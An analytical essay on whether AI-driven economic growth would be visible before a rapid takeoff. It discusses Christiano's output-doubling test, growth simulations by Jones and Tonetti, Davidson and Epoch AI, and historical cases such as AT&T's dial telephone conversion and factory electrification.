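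Spending on new data centres counts towards GDP, unlike higher share prices, but it is unlikely to pass the output-doubling test. In an economy of $100 trillion, an extra trillion dollars of investment adds at most 1 per cent to output, and growth slows again unless investment keeps rising. Christiano also thought new manufacturing capacity would go into making computers, while production of other goods, such as steel, would probably stay flat.

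Investing in AI before it is profitable also undermines part of the profitability argument. In 2018 Christiano expected profits from weaker AI to come before the strongest systems. If investors fund the strongest systems in the hope of future profits, developers can build them before weaker AI has earned much or changed anything. Large investments are therefore a warning that people expect a takeoff, but they also make it easier for one to happen without earlier growth.

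### Christiano's restatement in terms of revenue

In his comment on *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, Christiano said the biggest question was probably how much revenue AI would earn before it became transformative. If revenue reached tens of trillions of dollars a year, he thought a slow takeoff was very likely. If it reached only tens or hundreds of billions, the outcome would depend strongly on how much investors were willing to bet on AI.

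When Christiano wrote, he guessed that AI revenue was in the billions and growing between twofold and fourfold a year. Going from $10 billion to $10 trillion takes ten years if revenue doubles annually, just over six if it triples and five if it quadruples. The forecast therefore depends on how soon transformative AI arrives. Christiano thought the 2030s most likely, which left enough time. Someone who expected transformative AI within three or four years would have had little reason to expect revenue to reach trillions first, whether or not tasks were complements.

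AI revenue can grow substantially without speeding up GDP growth, for example when clinics replace receptionists with software. If AI companies earned $10 trillion a year this way and the displaced workers found no other work, a tenth of the income in a $100 trillion economy would shift from workers to AI companies while output stayed the same. Christiano's claim that weaker AI will be a very large business before takeoff could therefore be true even if his claim about output was false. High AI revenue also doesn't show that a four-year doubling of output will come before a one-year doubling.

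Very strong complementarity could also keep revenue low, because tasks that get cheaper then take a smaller share of spending. If competing companies sold AI work for little more than the cost of running it, machines might do most of the economy's tasks but account for only a few per cent of its income. Yudkowsky made a related point about Codex, OpenAI's programming model, saying that competition could leave its sellers earning much less than the value it produced. Low revenue would therefore count against Christiano's view less than high revenue would support it.

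Revenue also distinguishes Yudkowsky's forecast from Christiano's only when it is very large. In 2021 Yudkowsky could imagine AI companions becoming a hundred-billion-dollar industry within ten years. When Christiano described an AI industry with trillions in research spending and probably trillions in revenue, Yudkowsky said it sounded "pretty darn prohibited" by his own model. He later qualified this, saying the dangerous system might be an odd prototype from outside the main industry, much as the Wright brothers' aircraft came from outside the large vehicle companies.

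### When backloading defeats the profitability argument

Output can stay ordinary until just before takeoff only if displaced workers add little elsewhere. The table below applies the ten-task arithmetic to a whole economy that automates at a steady pace. It shows how much output rises in the four years before its first one-year doubling. If output at least doubles in those four years, the economy passes Christiano's test.

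| Freed workers who can move to the remaining tasks | Automation takes 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.5-fold | 3-fold | 3-fold |
| Half | 1.4-fold | 2.4-fold | 2.7-fold |
| One in ten | 1.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 1.9-fold |
| None | No rise | No rise | No rise |

If automation takes ten years or more, the takeoff is fast only in the bottom two rows. If it takes three years, the takeoff is fast in every row, but in the top row this is because three years is too short for a four-year doubling. Output in that row still rises by half in the first year, so the growth is easy to see.

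The value of automation arrives late only if few people can move into the remaining work and ways around that work are worth very little. Firms might get around it with a simplified product or a machine that does the last task badly, or a new kind of firm might not need it. These workarounds are most plausibly worth little where mistakes are disastrous or the law reserves the work for people.

The remaining bottlenecks must then disappear at nearly the same time in a large part of the economy. This could happen if machines gain an ability whose absence had caused many of the bottlenecks, or if a government lifts a general ban, which is close to the case Christiano conceded in 2021. Enough machines must also already exist for output to double within a year. Otherwise the economy has to build them first, and growth rises during that time.

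Under these conditions, weaker AI could be extremely profitable, because firms would pay for it to save wages, but its profits would not imply visible growth. Those profits would disappear only if competition drove prices down to cost or regulators kept AI out of most markets. In either case, developers would need investors willing to fund the last steps without having seen the earlier ones make money.

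## Simulations of future growth

Economists and AI researchers have used simulations to estimate how much growth would appear before machines could do every task. The estimates range from 2.5 per cent a year in 2075 to more than 20 per cent a year once machines do 30 per cent of tasks. These models differ more in how fast machines improve and how soon they replace people than in whether they treat tasks as complements.

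### Research that speeds up automation

Formulas for a fixed set of perfected tasks give the size of a gain but not when it arrives. In version 0.4 of their paper, from March 2026, Jones and Tonetti add time by letting research drive automation. The economy spends a constant share of its output on research to produce ideas. When the model follows past US business, a 1 per cent larger stock of ideas makes machines about 4 per cent more productive at every task and people only 0.5 per cent more productive. Machines then become cheaper than people at more tasks, so firms switch to machines, output rises, and research gets more money. Research also uses the same goods as the rest of the economy, so automating production automates research too.

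Ideas get harder to find, which works against this loop. Each time the stock of ideas doubles in the model, the economy needs eight times as much research to keep the stock growing at the same rate. Jones and Tonetti combine these forces in a quantity, Φ, roughly the percentage by which output per person eventually rises when research spending rises by 1 per cent. If people's share of tasks shrinks towards zero without reaching it, growth settles at a steady rate when Φ is below 1 and explodes when Φ is above 1.

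### Two versions of the future

In the slower of the two calibrations, machines improve at the same pace as in past US business, where machines' productivity at a given task has risen 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's. Growth in income per person rises gradually from 2 per cent a year to 2.5 per cent by 2075. In 2060, income is 13 per cent higher than it would have been if growth had stayed at 2 per cent.

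Jones and Tonetti run this calibration under three assumptions about the share of tasks people keep in the long run. If people always keep 3 per cent of tasks, growth eventually falls to half a per cent a year. If machines take over every task, growth explodes. If people's share shrinks for ever without reaching zero, the owners of machines continue to receive a little over a third of income and growth keeps rising slowly. The three paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years, so no one could use growth statistics from that period to predict which one the economy would follow.

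Φ is 0.95 in this calibration, which implies that growth in the ending without a final date would eventually reach 19 per cent a year. That figure is sensitive to Φ, since the same formula gives 9 per cent when Φ is 0.90 and no limit when Φ is above 1.

In the faster calibration, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 per cent, passes 6 per cent by 2030 and approaches 10 per cent in 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. The model no longer describes anything real at that point, but its results for earlier years can still be informative. Φ is about 2 here, and Jones and Tonetti note that one might have expected an explosion much sooner than forty years after the start.

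The results have changed between versions. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows growth in the fast case rising from 4.7 per cent to 7.3 and then 13 per cent. Bayesian Investor, discussing a version with the same 13 per cent, dates that growth rate to 2040 and gives σ as 0.2 instead of 0.3. The slow case has changed less. In February, Jones put income in what appears to be 2060 at 19 per cent above trend. The figure was 13 per cent in the March paper and 15 per cent in the May slides.

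### Slow growth and hidden growth

Jones sums up the simulations as "Growth could indeed explode — but slowly!" Someone who believes that the value of automation arrives late might expect the same bottlenecks to produce decades of invisible progress followed by a surge. The two predictions differ because of what displaced workers do.

In the ending where people's share of tasks shrinks for ever, Jones and Tonetti show that growth in income per person is approximately:

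growth = improvement of people at their tasks + (yearly shrinkage of the human share of tasks) ÷ (1 − σ)

Even with σ at 0, a year in which machines take over 2 per cent of the remaining human tasks would add 2 per cent to income. Stronger complementarity reduces the gain from each step of automation, but every step still raises output because the workers it frees move immediately to the remaining tasks. Slow growth in this model therefore implies slow automation. The model cannot produce an economy in which machines take over most of the remaining work but output hardly rises, because it assumes that displaced workers can change tasks.

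Gains still come late. In the abstract of a related paper, Jones writes that growth accelerates only once machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He adds that harm may come sooner, because damaging one of these links can be enough to break the chain. For example, an AI that is superhuman at software could help somebody hack the financial system long before it made the country rich.

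In the Conversable Economist post *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), the managing editor of the journal that published Jones's article also expects changes of this kind to take a few decades rather than a year or two. That is a reasonable reading of the slow calibration, but it fits the fast one badly because growth there is already three times its historical average by 2030.

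### Disputed assumptions

The fast calibration begins in about 2020 with growth of 4.2 per cent, more than twice the average US rate since 1870. Actual growth was far lower, so even if the shape of the path is right, its dates are probably too early.

Coey objects that the model treats all ideas alike and so leaves out AI that specifically improves AI. It also has no digital workers, whose numbers could grow with investment and relieve the shortage of human labour. He also doubts that the rules by which research produces ideas will stay the same when AI can search and recombine earlier work. If, for example, each doubling of the stock of ideas required four times as much research instead of eight, and nothing else changed, Φ in the slow calibration would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4. Growth would then eventually explode instead of levelling off, though this might still take many decades.

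Bayesian Investor accepts the model but disputes its inputs, and expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040 because general-purpose robots will arrive early in that forecast. Bayesian Investor also objects that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show what recent AI can do, and attributes the slow growth almost entirely to the low σ. But both calibrations in the March paper have the same σ. They differ only in how fast machines improve and in the starting values, which are adjusted to fit, yet one gives growth of 2.5 per cent in 2075 and the other gives infinite income before 2060.

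The slow calibration could also overstate future growth, because the measurements behind it are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT estimate how many tasks machines had taken over since 1950. If the true rate was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate of the yearly gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points to 0.1, leaving little reason to expect growth to accelerate at all.

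### Davidson's takeoff model

Tom Davidson's 2023 model for Open Philanthropy starts from computing power instead of past automation. Better algorithms and more spending on chips allow developers to train more capable systems, which can do a larger share of cognitive tasks, including the research that produces better chips and algorithms. His central estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks to all of them.

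Davidson kept this measure of ability separate from AI's impact on the economy. He counted a task as one AI could readily do if an organisation could profitably automate it after at most a year of engineering and reorganisation, whether or not any had done so. Regulation and slow adoption could therefore delay the economic impact without changing his measure of takeoff.

He set his bottleneck parameter, the r in the constant-elasticity formula, at −0.5 for cognitive tasks in producing goods and services. That corresponds to a σ of 0.67, so the tasks are complements, but much weaker ones than Jones and Tonetti's. If machines became infinitely productive at a third of the tasks and productivity at the rest did not change, total cognitive output would rise to 2.25 times its original level. With σ at 0.3, it would rise by 19 per cent.

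### Epoch AI's GATE model

*GATE* (2025), by the research group Epoch AI, builds on Davidson's approach and takes several hardware estimates from him. In the model, investment buys computing power and research, these allow AI to do more tasks, and the extra output pays for more investment. Users can change the settings and see how the forecast responds. By default r is −0.65, which makes σ about 0.61, and σ can range from 0.17 to 0.83.

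Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* reports that with the default settings, growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI does only 30 per cent of tasks. Growth above 30 per cent requires AI to do roughly 50 to 70 per cent of tasks. Empiricrafting's *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode by two sceptical economists, highlights the default forecast of 23 per cent world growth in 2027, about eight times the usual rate.

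Complementarity explains only part of the gap between this result and Jones and Tonetti's. GATE's production formula gives labour tasks a weight of 0.65 and physical capital a weight of 0.35. The table uses each model's σ in that formula to show how far output could rise if machines did an unlimited amount of the automated tasks and the stock of other capital stayed the same. The lower figure in each range assumes that displaced workers do no other work, and the higher figure assumes that they all move to the remaining tasks. These figures are calculations from the formula, not forecasts by the models' builders.

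| Source of σ | σ | 30% of tasks automated | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jones and Tonetti | 0.3 | 1.1 to 1.4 times | 1.2 to 1.9 | 1.9 to 8.5 |
| GATE | 0.61 | 1.4 to 1.8 | 2.0 to 3.1 | 10 to 45 |
| Davidson | 0.67 | 1.6 to 2.0 | 2.5 to 3.9 | 20 to 89 |

With GATE's σ and workers who move to the remaining tasks, automating 30 per cent of tasks raises output at most 1.8-fold. That gain amounts to growth of 22 per cent a year if it is spread over three years, or an ordinary-looking 2 per cent if it is spread over thirty. With Jones and Tonetti's σ, automating the same share over three years would bring growth of about 12 per cent a year if workers moved and 3 per cent if they did not. Of these three-year cases, only the one with 3 per cent growth would look ordinary.

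GATE's default σ is weakly supported. Epoch AI derived it from a 2019 review by Knoblach and colleagues, whose estimates for the whole economy range from 0.45 to 0.87. Those estimates measure how easily capital replaces labour. As Jones and Tonetti point out, that differs from how easily one task replaces another once firms can respond by automating more tasks.

Two of GATE's assumptions also bring growth forward. The first is that a single planner decides how much to invest, wants to maximise everyone's welfare and, in the standard version, knows in advance how much computing power full automation will take. The second is that AI without a body can replace people at every task, although in practice physical work would need robots. Epoch AI's *Announcing GATE* acknowledges that this second assumption leads to unrealistic predictions, such as 20 per cent of world output going into AI at once.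 However, GATE has no technological progress outside AI, and AI in the model cannot speed up research in medicine or materials. Epoch AI thinks this omission could make the forecasts too cautious.

An optional setting makes the planner less sure how automation depends on computing power. Several possible relationships look the same up to some point, after which all but one level off short of full automation. The planner learns which one is true only when automation reaches that point, and invests less until then. As in Jones and Tonetti's slow calibration, it is impossible to tell from the data which outcome will occur until one is close.

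### Testing the paths against the output-doubling criterion

Christiano's criterion asks whether output doubles over four years before it first doubles in one. Growth that feeds on itself can follow a path on which output becomes infinite at some date T. A simple formula for such a path is:

output = 1/(T − t)ᵏ

Here t is the present date, and k controls the shape. With τ years left before T, the next d years multiply output by (τ/(τ − d))ᵏ. Setting this equal to 2 gives the moment at which a doubling that takes d years begins:

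τ = d × a, where a = 1/(1 − 2^(−1/k))

The one-year doubling therefore begins a years before T. The four-year doubling begins 4a years before T and ends 4a − 4 years before it. For the four-year doubling to end by the time the one-year doubling begins, 4a − 4 must be at least a, so a must be at least 4/3. That requires 2^(−1/k) to be at least 1/4, which is true whenever k is at least 1/2.

| k | Growth rate multiplies by this each time output doubles | Four-year doubling ends | One-year doubling begins |
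|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.4 | 9.7 years before T | 3.4 years before T |
| 1 | 2 | 4 years | 2 years |
| 1/2 | 4 | 1.33 years | 1.33 years |
| 1/4 | 16 | 0.27 years | 1.07 years |

The second column explains the result. On these paths the growth rate is k/(T − t), so it rises by a factor of 2^(1/k) each time output doubles. Such a takeoff fails the criterion only if the growth rate more than quadruples while output doubles. The parallel condition, that an eight-year doubling comes before a two-year one, gives the same threshold, because doubling both intervals just doubles all the times remaining until T.

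Jones and Tonetti's fast calibration passes the test easily. Output per person roughly doubles between 2030 and 2040, while its growth rate rises by a factor of 1.6, from 6.1 to 9.6 per cent. A curve with k at about 1.7 and T in the late 2050s fits those two growth rates. On that curve, output rises about fourfold in the four years before the first one-year doubling begins. The simulation describes income per person in the United States rather than world output, but population growth is too slow to change the result.

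GATE's default path also passes if growth stays between 19 and 100 per cent for at least four years. That seems likely, since Epoch AI describes the gains as arriving over roughly a decade. GDP would then give advance warning of the takeoff, although a jump to 23 per cent in 2027 would leave very little time between the first sign and a transformed economy.

On some growth paths, output never doubles within a single year. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a survey, describes a simulation by Korinek and Suh in which machines reach full automation within twenty years and growth rises to about 18 per cent a year, while wages fall by about 85 per cent. At that rate output takes just over four years to double. Christiano's test does not apply to such an economy, even though it would be transformed for anyone living on wages.

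### Paths that would fail

In Jones and Tonetti's growth formula, output doubles when the human share of tasks falls by 38 per cent, for example from 10 per cent of all tasks to 6.2 per cent. This assumes that σ is 0.3, workers can move freely and there are enough machines. By the criterion, the takeoff is fast if the human share falls by 38 per cent in a single year, without having fallen that much over any earlier four-year period.

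Davidson's central estimate of AI's abilities would produce a path like this if firms used every new ability immediately. Suppose machines take over the first 20 per cent of tasks in four years and the rest at a steady pace over the next three. With his σ, GATE's formula and workers who move between tasks, output rises about 1.5-fold in the first four years and 2.2-fold in the fifth. The takeoff fails the test even though each step of partial automation adds a lot to output. Shortages of chips or robots would spread the later gains over more years and could make it pass. Delays in adoption could either spread out the gains or concentrate them, since firms that had put off several generations of AI might adopt them all at once.

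Jones and Tonetti's model cannot produce this bunching of gains, because its tasks lie in a smooth order of difficulty. GATE also ranks tasks on a single scale, and its users can assume only that displaced workers all move freely or that they leave the labour force for good. Epoch AI omitted intermediate cases because they would make the planner's problem much harder to solve. Neither model includes a regulator who holds back automation across a whole industry and later allows it, or a single missing ability that delays automation in many industries.

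## The historical record

Telephone companies and factories waited decades for the full gains from machines that already existed. The gains could arrive overnight in a single town or building, but they spread through the country slowly. National data also offer some evidence on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which nobody can observe directly.

### Estimates of the elasticity of substitution

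Economists have often measured a related quantity, the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. It shows how far firms shift from workers to machines when machines become cheaper relative to wages. Jones and Tonetti rely on three sources for this elasticity. In a 2022 review of earlier estimates, Gechert and colleagues argued for a mean of 0.3. In 2021, Oberfield and Raval put the elasticity between 0.5 and 0.7, and in 2025, Young put it at about 0.4 to 0.5.

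In the task model, these figures are upper bounds on σ. When computers get cheaper, an accounting firm can buy more of them for the calculations they already do, and it can also use them for work that clerks used to do, such as sending invoices. The elasticity between capital and labour includes both responses, but σ includes only the first, so σ should be lower. How much lower depends on how many tasks firms automated during the period an estimate covers, and that number can't be inferred from the estimates alone.

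Jones and Tonetti's choice of 0.3 for σ is consistent with all three sources, but so is 0.1. If displaced workers do no other work, the formula for perfected tasks implies that infinitely productive cognitive work would raise GDP by 5 per cent at a σ of 0.1, 19 per cent at 0.3 and 158 per cent at 0.7. The estimates make it likely that tasks are complements, but the size of the effect remains very uncertain.

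### What computers earn

Jones and Tonetti also look at the share of US private business income that goes to the owners of computers. This share rose from about 3.7 per cent to 4.3 per cent during the dot-com boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 per cent. Computing power multiplied and became much cheaper over the same years, so one would expect the share to fall if σ is below 1.

The evidence is weaker than it appears, because computers were also getting cheaper in the late 1990s, when their share rose. The task model can explain the rise if businesses were giving computers new tasks fast enough to outweigh the falling cost of the old ones. But then nobody can work out σ from the share without knowing how many tasks computers took over. Starting in 2000 also exaggerates the decline, since that was the top of a boom. Compared with the level before the boom, the share has fallen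 by 0.7 percentage points instead of 1.3.

Other changes could have lowered the share whatever the value of σ. Many chips are now built into cars and machine tools, and their earnings may count as income from that equipment. Most firms own their computers, so statisticians have to estimate what the machines would earn in rent. Lower interest rates or computers losing value more slowly would lower that estimate, and so reduce the measured share, even if firms used computers exactly as before.

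### US growth since 1950

Total factor productivity is the part of output that the quantity of capital and labour cannot explain. In US private business it grew by an average of 1.2 per cent a year between 1950 and 2023. Jones and Tonetti split this growth into two parts:

productivity growth = improvement of people at their tasks and all other causes + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

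Output per unit of labour, adjusted for changes in labour's share of income, grew by 2.3 per cent a year. Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines took over 1.7 per cent of the remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, concentrating workers on fewer tasks accounts for 1.7 ÷ 0.7, or 2.4 points of growth. That leaves about −0.1 per cent for the first part of the formula, so the second part must account for all productivity growth. Since capital received 35 per cent of income on average, machines must have improved about 3.6 points a year faster than people.

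The data count better education as additional labour, which makes it more plausible that people otherwise hardly improved in seventy years. Jones and Tonetti also think a graduate today would probably not be much better than a graduate in 1950 at writing essays or inverting matrices without a computer.

Automation's measured contribution to growth depends on whether one counts only the switch to a machine or also the gains that come later. In the task model, the switch itself adds nothing. Jones and Tonetti compare this to measuring how much growth comes from new companies, which is very little if one counts only a company's first year and nearly all of it if one counts everything that companies founded since 1900 have done.

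To include the later gains, they suppose that firms stopped giving new tasks to machines in 1950, while machines kept getting better at the tasks they already did. Those tasks would have become so cheap that their share of spending fell almost to zero, and further improvement in them would have added little to productivity. At least 87 per cent of productivity growth would not have happened. Productivity in 2023 would have been about 12 per cent higher than in 1950, instead of about 2.4 times as high.

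The table gives the minimum share of productivity growth that each part of the economy would have lost.

| Part of the economy | Automation stops in | σ = 0.1 | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private business | 1950 | 57% | 87% | 134% |
| Agriculture | 1950 | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Computers | 1987 | 14% | 20% | 30% |
| Motor vehicles | 1987 | 48% | 57% | 74% |
| Retail trade | 1987 | 37% | 50% | 73% |
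| Software | 1987 | 25% | 50% | 95% |

A loss of more than 100 per cent means productivity would have fallen. The loss gets larger as σ rises because, under this method, automation then accounts for more of the growth in output per unit of labour and everything else accounts for less. The 87 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how strong bottlenecks are.

### ChatGPT as a source of historical data

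The rate of automation is the weakest estimate in this calculation. Jones and Tonetti considered paying research assistants to search the literature on each industry, but used ChatGPT's Deep Research instead. They asked it to list essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each task at roughly ten-year intervals. The average estimate for private business rises from 33 per cent in 1950 to 81 per cent in 2023.

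Jones and Tonetti have not yet repeated the exercise enough times to say how much the answers vary. In their instructions for the car industry, they also mistakenly told ChatGPT to consider what fraction of farms had automated each task. A deeper problem is that every task on the car industry's list had to exist both in 1950 and today, which excludes new work such as programming a welding robot. They treat such work as a new way of doing an old task, which keeps the model simple but makes it harder to say how much of today's work machines do.

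Small errors in the rate have large effects. At half the rate ChatGPT reported, the minimum gap between machines and people almost disappears, and stopping automation in 1950 might have reduced productivity growth by as little as 3 per cent, by Jones and Tonetti's formula. Their estimates have also changed. The summary of a talk they gave in February 2026 attributed around half of past growth to automation, while the March paper attributed at least 87 per cent. The estimated gap fell from 5 points a year in the summary to 3.6 in the paper.

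If ChatGPT's estimate is anywhere near right, machines have taken over most of the tasks that people did in 1950. Output per unit of labour rose about fivefold over the same period, because displaced workers moved to other tasks and had better equipment. On these rough figures, output grew as tasks were automated, rather than staying flat until the last ones were.

### AT&T's telephone exchanges

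In 1889 Almon Strowger, an undertaker in Kansas City, invented a machine that could connect telephone calls. The story goes that the local operator was married to a rival undertaker and was sending Strowger's callers to her husband. At the time, operators connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard.

AT&T, which dominated the US telephone business, installed its first dial telephones thirty years later, in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919. By 1930 about 32 per cent of its telephones used automatic switching, and by 1940 about 60 per cent did. The company completed the conversion on 4 June 1978 on Santa Catalina Island, California, which had about 2,000 inhabitants.

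AT&T had good reason to move faster. A network of 45,000 subscribers has more than a billion possible connections, so switching calls by hand became much harder as cities grew. In 1917 the company's engineers estimated that machines would reduce the number of operators it needed by 70 to 80 per cent. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and more than half of its workers were operators. In 1930 an internal memorandum warned that the company, at its current rate of growth, would soon need most of the young women in American cities.

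Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, attribute much of the delay in automating telephone operators' work to how many other activities depended on the operators. Besides connecting calls, they timed them, wrote the tickets the company used to bill customers, helped callers who did not know a number, and dealt with faults. If a machine only connected calls, someone still had to do the rest.

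Even the telephone numbers were unsuitable for dialing. In a city with several exchanges, a caller gave the operator the name of an exchange and a four-digit number. Callers could not dial the name themselves until AT&T put letters next to the digits on the dial, which let them enter the first letters of the exchange's name.

The company also had to supply new handsets and directories and rewire its exchanges or put up new buildings. It needed equipment to pass calls between automatic exchanges and those that still used operators. Local managers hired mechanics and kept temporary operators for the months before the change. Customers learned to dial from newspaper announcements, radio, film previews and demonstrations. The cost of running an exchange shifted from wages to equipment, and regulators had to approve any change in prices. Some local companies raised their rates when dial service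 arrived, citing the added expense.

### Why replacing only the switchboard might not pay

Feigenbaum and Gross model a business with one central task that every other activity depends on. Automating a task saves money, but so does using the same technology, manual or automatic, for the central task and the activities around it. A business that automates only the central task loses the second saving.

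Suppose an activity costs $100 when its methods differ from those of the central task, and matching them saves $20. Automating the activity's own work saves $15, and automating its share of the central task saves another $15. The activity then costs $80 if everything is done by hand, $85 if the business automates only the central task, and $50 if it automates both. Such a business would not replace only its switchboards even if the machines were free, but it could cut its running costs by more than a third by changing everything together.

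This is backloading within a single business, and it requires only that mismatched methods be expensive. But the model leaves out that AT&T made the mismatch cheaper, using equipment that linked the two kinds of exchange. This let the company convert one city at a time, and people kept doing much of the work around the switch.

The machine's limitations also delayed adoption. AT&T tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s and found that it saved little and gave no better service than operators did. Machines did not match operators for speed and accuracy until about 1917. Some independent companies had already adopted Strowger's system by 1904, when AT&T's engineers visited their exchanges in Chicago, Dayton and elsewhere. The independents' earlier adoption suggests that AT&T's existing arrangements held it back. However, many independents had a different motive, since small rural exchanges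 struggled to staff a switchboard through the night.

Regulation and the lack of competition could also have slowed AT&T's automation. Feigenbaum and Gross doubt this, since regulators let the company earn a return on its capital, which gave it a reason to buy equipment. Britain and Australia, where government postal services ran the telephones, took about as long. Britain opened its first automatic exchange in 1912 and closed its last manual one in 1976, while Australia took from 1912 to 1991.

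### One night in a town, sixty years in a country

The sixty years between the conversions of Norfolk and Santa Catalina had more to do with the size of towns. Because the number of possible connections grows quickly with the number of subscribers, automatic switching saved far more in a large city than in a small town. By 1940, 98 per cent of the fifty largest cities in Feigenbaum and Gross's sample had converted at least partly, compared with 31 per cent of cities ranked 101st to 500th and 7 per cent of smaller ones. More than two fifths of Americans still lived in rural areas at the time. The Depression and wartime limits on copper also slowed the work, but each for only a few years.

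In most towns, everybody moved to dial service at once. Feigenbaum and Gross used newspaper reports to date the change in hundreds of cities, then compared census records from those cities with records from cities that had not yet converted. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators fell by between a third and a half. (Feigenbaum and Gross put the fall at nearly 50 per cent, but their coefficient works out at about 36 per cent.) Employment in the telephone industry as a whole fell by roughly a quarter, while the number of mechanics, clerks and electrical engineers grew. Since a census takes place only every ten years, these comparisons cannot show how quickly the other jobs changed.

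National figures show no jump in telephone calls per employee during the period when the big cities converted. Feigenbaum and Gross reproduce census data on the whole US telephone industry, which imply that calls per employee rose from about 79,000 a year in 1922 to 101,000 in 1937, or 1.6 per cent a year.

Some of the benefit would not appear in that figure. If AT&T had kept its switchboards, each additional subscriber would have made calls harder to connect, and calls per employee might have fallen. Automation therefore brought an important gain by keeping costs from rising as the network grew, which is easy to miss when looking only at growth rates.

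### Electric motors in factories

Feigenbaum and Gross give shared motive power as another example of a task on which every other activity depends. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long shafts near the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to each machine. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the engine, and the shafts kept turning even when most of the machines were idle.

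In his 1990 article *The Dynamo and the Computer*, the economic historian Paul David described how factories switched from steam to electricity. At first, many owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. That saved some fuel but left the factory much as it was. The larger gains came when each machine had its own small motor. Owners could then arrange machines in the order of the work, build lighter factories on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the others.

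Power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in US factories. They took about two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then grew much faster in the 1920s than in the previous decade. David found that productivity growth tended to accelerate more in industries that added more electric motors, and that the spread of motors could account statistically for about half of the acceleration.

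David's account fits the dates well, but a correlation across industries cannot show that motors caused the acceleration. Fast-growing industries build more new factories, which would have had electric motors anyway. Old buildings could also explain the delay more simply than a bottleneck. An owner with a sound steam-powered mill had little reason to abandon it until it wore out, even if he knew a new one would work better.

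The acceleration in the 1920s is the closest either case comes to a late surge. It lasted a decade, followed forty years of electric power, and hardly changed the path of the whole economy. Jones points out that average income in the United States has grown at about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, through electricity, engines, semiconductors and the internet. He suggests that growth might have slowed without them, so their effect may have been large even though the growth rate stayed about the same.

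### The productivity J-curve

Reorganising a business takes time away from making things. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson used this in a 2021 article, *The productivity J-curve*, to explain why productivity can look poor after a major invention. When staff design new procedures or learn to use new equipment, they create something valuable, but statisticians do not count most of it as output, so measured productivity falls below its true level. Later the new procedures help produce more goods, but statisticians do not count them as an input, so measured productivity rises above its true level. On a graph, the dip and recovery look like the letter J.

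Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit. Ten of them spend two years redesigning the work, and output drops to 90. Then all 100 work in production under the new system, and output rises to 120. Measured productivity rises by a third in one year. The effect on a whole economy depends on when other firms do the same.

| Year | Output if all firms begin in year 1 | Output if a tenth of firms begin each year |
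|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 90 | 99 |
| 2 | 90 | 98 |
| 3 | 120 | 100 |
| 6 | 120 | 106 |
| 10 | 120 | 114 |
| 12 | 120 | 120 |

If firms begin at different times, national output dips by only 2 per cent and then grows by about 2 per cent a year. The sharp J in each firm's output almost disappears from the national total. AT&T's exchanges followed this pattern, since each town changed overnight but the changeovers were spread over six decades.

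A dip in output is weak evidence that a surge will follow, because a firm that spends two years on a reorganisation that fails has the same low output at first as one that succeeds. The telephone switch and the electric motor could both do their own task well long before most users had adopted them. The delay came from old buildings, small markets and the work of changing everything around the machine, not from a last task that no machine could do, which is the cause in the usual argument for backloaded value.

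Technologies that need little reorganisation have spread much faster. Feigenbaum and Gross mention hybrid seed corn, which farmers could plant without changing much else, and antibiotics, which doctors could prescribe without changing how they practised. By contrast, US shops that adopted barcode scanners in the 1970s needed new stock-control software, and manufacturers had to print codes on their packaging.

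An invention that needed no new buildings or equipment could therefore spread through a country faster than dial telephones or electric motors did. But backloaded value depends on automating the last human task in a process, and that happened in neither case. After AT&T's exchanges became automatic, people still answered enquiries, connected many long-distance calls and repaired the lines, and factories with electric motors still needed workers at almost every machine. These histories show how long partial automation can take to produce economic gains, but not how fast output rises when a process becomes fully automated.

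## Experiments and workplace records

Since 2022, millions of programmers have started using AI, and the sites where they store their code record each stage of the work. These records let researchers measure how much of a gain in writing code carries through to released programs, and most of it is lost before release. In experiments in supermarkets and startups, by contrast, gains grew beyond the task or tool that started them.

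### Cashiers who no longer take payment

Supermarket cashiers usually scan and pack a customer's shopping, then take payment. At some counters in Singapore, customers pay at a machine and the cashier only scans and packs. Gong and Png (2023), in *Automation Enables Specialization*, ran an experiment in four outlets of a supermarket group that had both kinds of counter. Cashiers rotated between the two, so Gong and Png could compare each cashier's speed at both, allowing for the day and hour.

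Cashiers scanned more than 10 per cent faster when they did not have to take payment, and the slower ones improved most. Gong and Png attribute this to the mental demands of handling payments, especially cash, which leave less effort for scanning. At conventional counters, cashiers who scanned 1 per cent faster took about 0.66 per cent longer to collect the money.

Suppose a cashier spends 90 seconds scanning each customer's goods and 30 seconds taking payment, so she serves 30 customers an hour. If a machine takes over payment, she can serve 40. If she also scans 10 per cent faster, she can serve 44. Automating a quarter of her work would then raise her output by 47 per cent.

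The result supports the idea behind Gans and Goldfarb's model, that people do their remaining tasks better once a machine takes over another. In their model the improvement comes from having more time for each task, whereas the cashiers worked faster. In both cases the benefit comes while people still do some of the tasks, which is the opposite of backloaded value.

The experiment can't separate the effect of the machine from the effect of specialising. Separating them would require a third kind of counter, where one person scans and another takes the money, and supermarkets do not seem to use them. Gong and Png found no strong evidence that different customers chose the new counters, but they could not rule it out. Part of the gain also comes from customers doing unpaid work. Faster scanning shortens the queue but doesn't necessarily increase grocery sales.

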